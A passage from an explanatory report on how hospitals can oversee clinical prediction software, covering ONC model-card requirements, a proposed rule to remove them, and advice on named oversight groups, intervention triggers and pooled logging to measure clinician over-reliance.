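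These cards could help a hospital notice that a company tested its model on patients very different from the hospital's own, but they don't show how the hospital's clinicians respond. They also don't cover scores that a hospital builds itself, because the hospital isn't supplying them as part of certified software.

Even this requirement may disappear. In December 2025, ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025) proposed removing the model cards, and the office's website still described the plan as a proposed rule in late August 2026. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that the proposal would also remove related risk-management elements, and that the office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. Without the cards, the people who choose a hospital's software would find it harder to compare products,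 even if few doctors open a card while treating a patient.

A hospital that takes on the monitoring should make one named group responsible for each tool. The group should include clinicians who use the tool and someone who can analyse the log. It needs the authority to change a threshold, replace a recommendation with a percentage or switch the tool off. It should decide in advance what would trigger each step, because a hospital that has just paid for a product will be tempted to explain away bad results.

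Small hospitals may see too few wrong recommendations to measure over-reliance on their own. They could pool their data if they all record the software's output, the clinician's action and the patient's outcome in the same way. This is easiest to arrange before purchase, when a hospital can require the company, in the contract, to supply complete logs, including predictions the software calculated but did not show.
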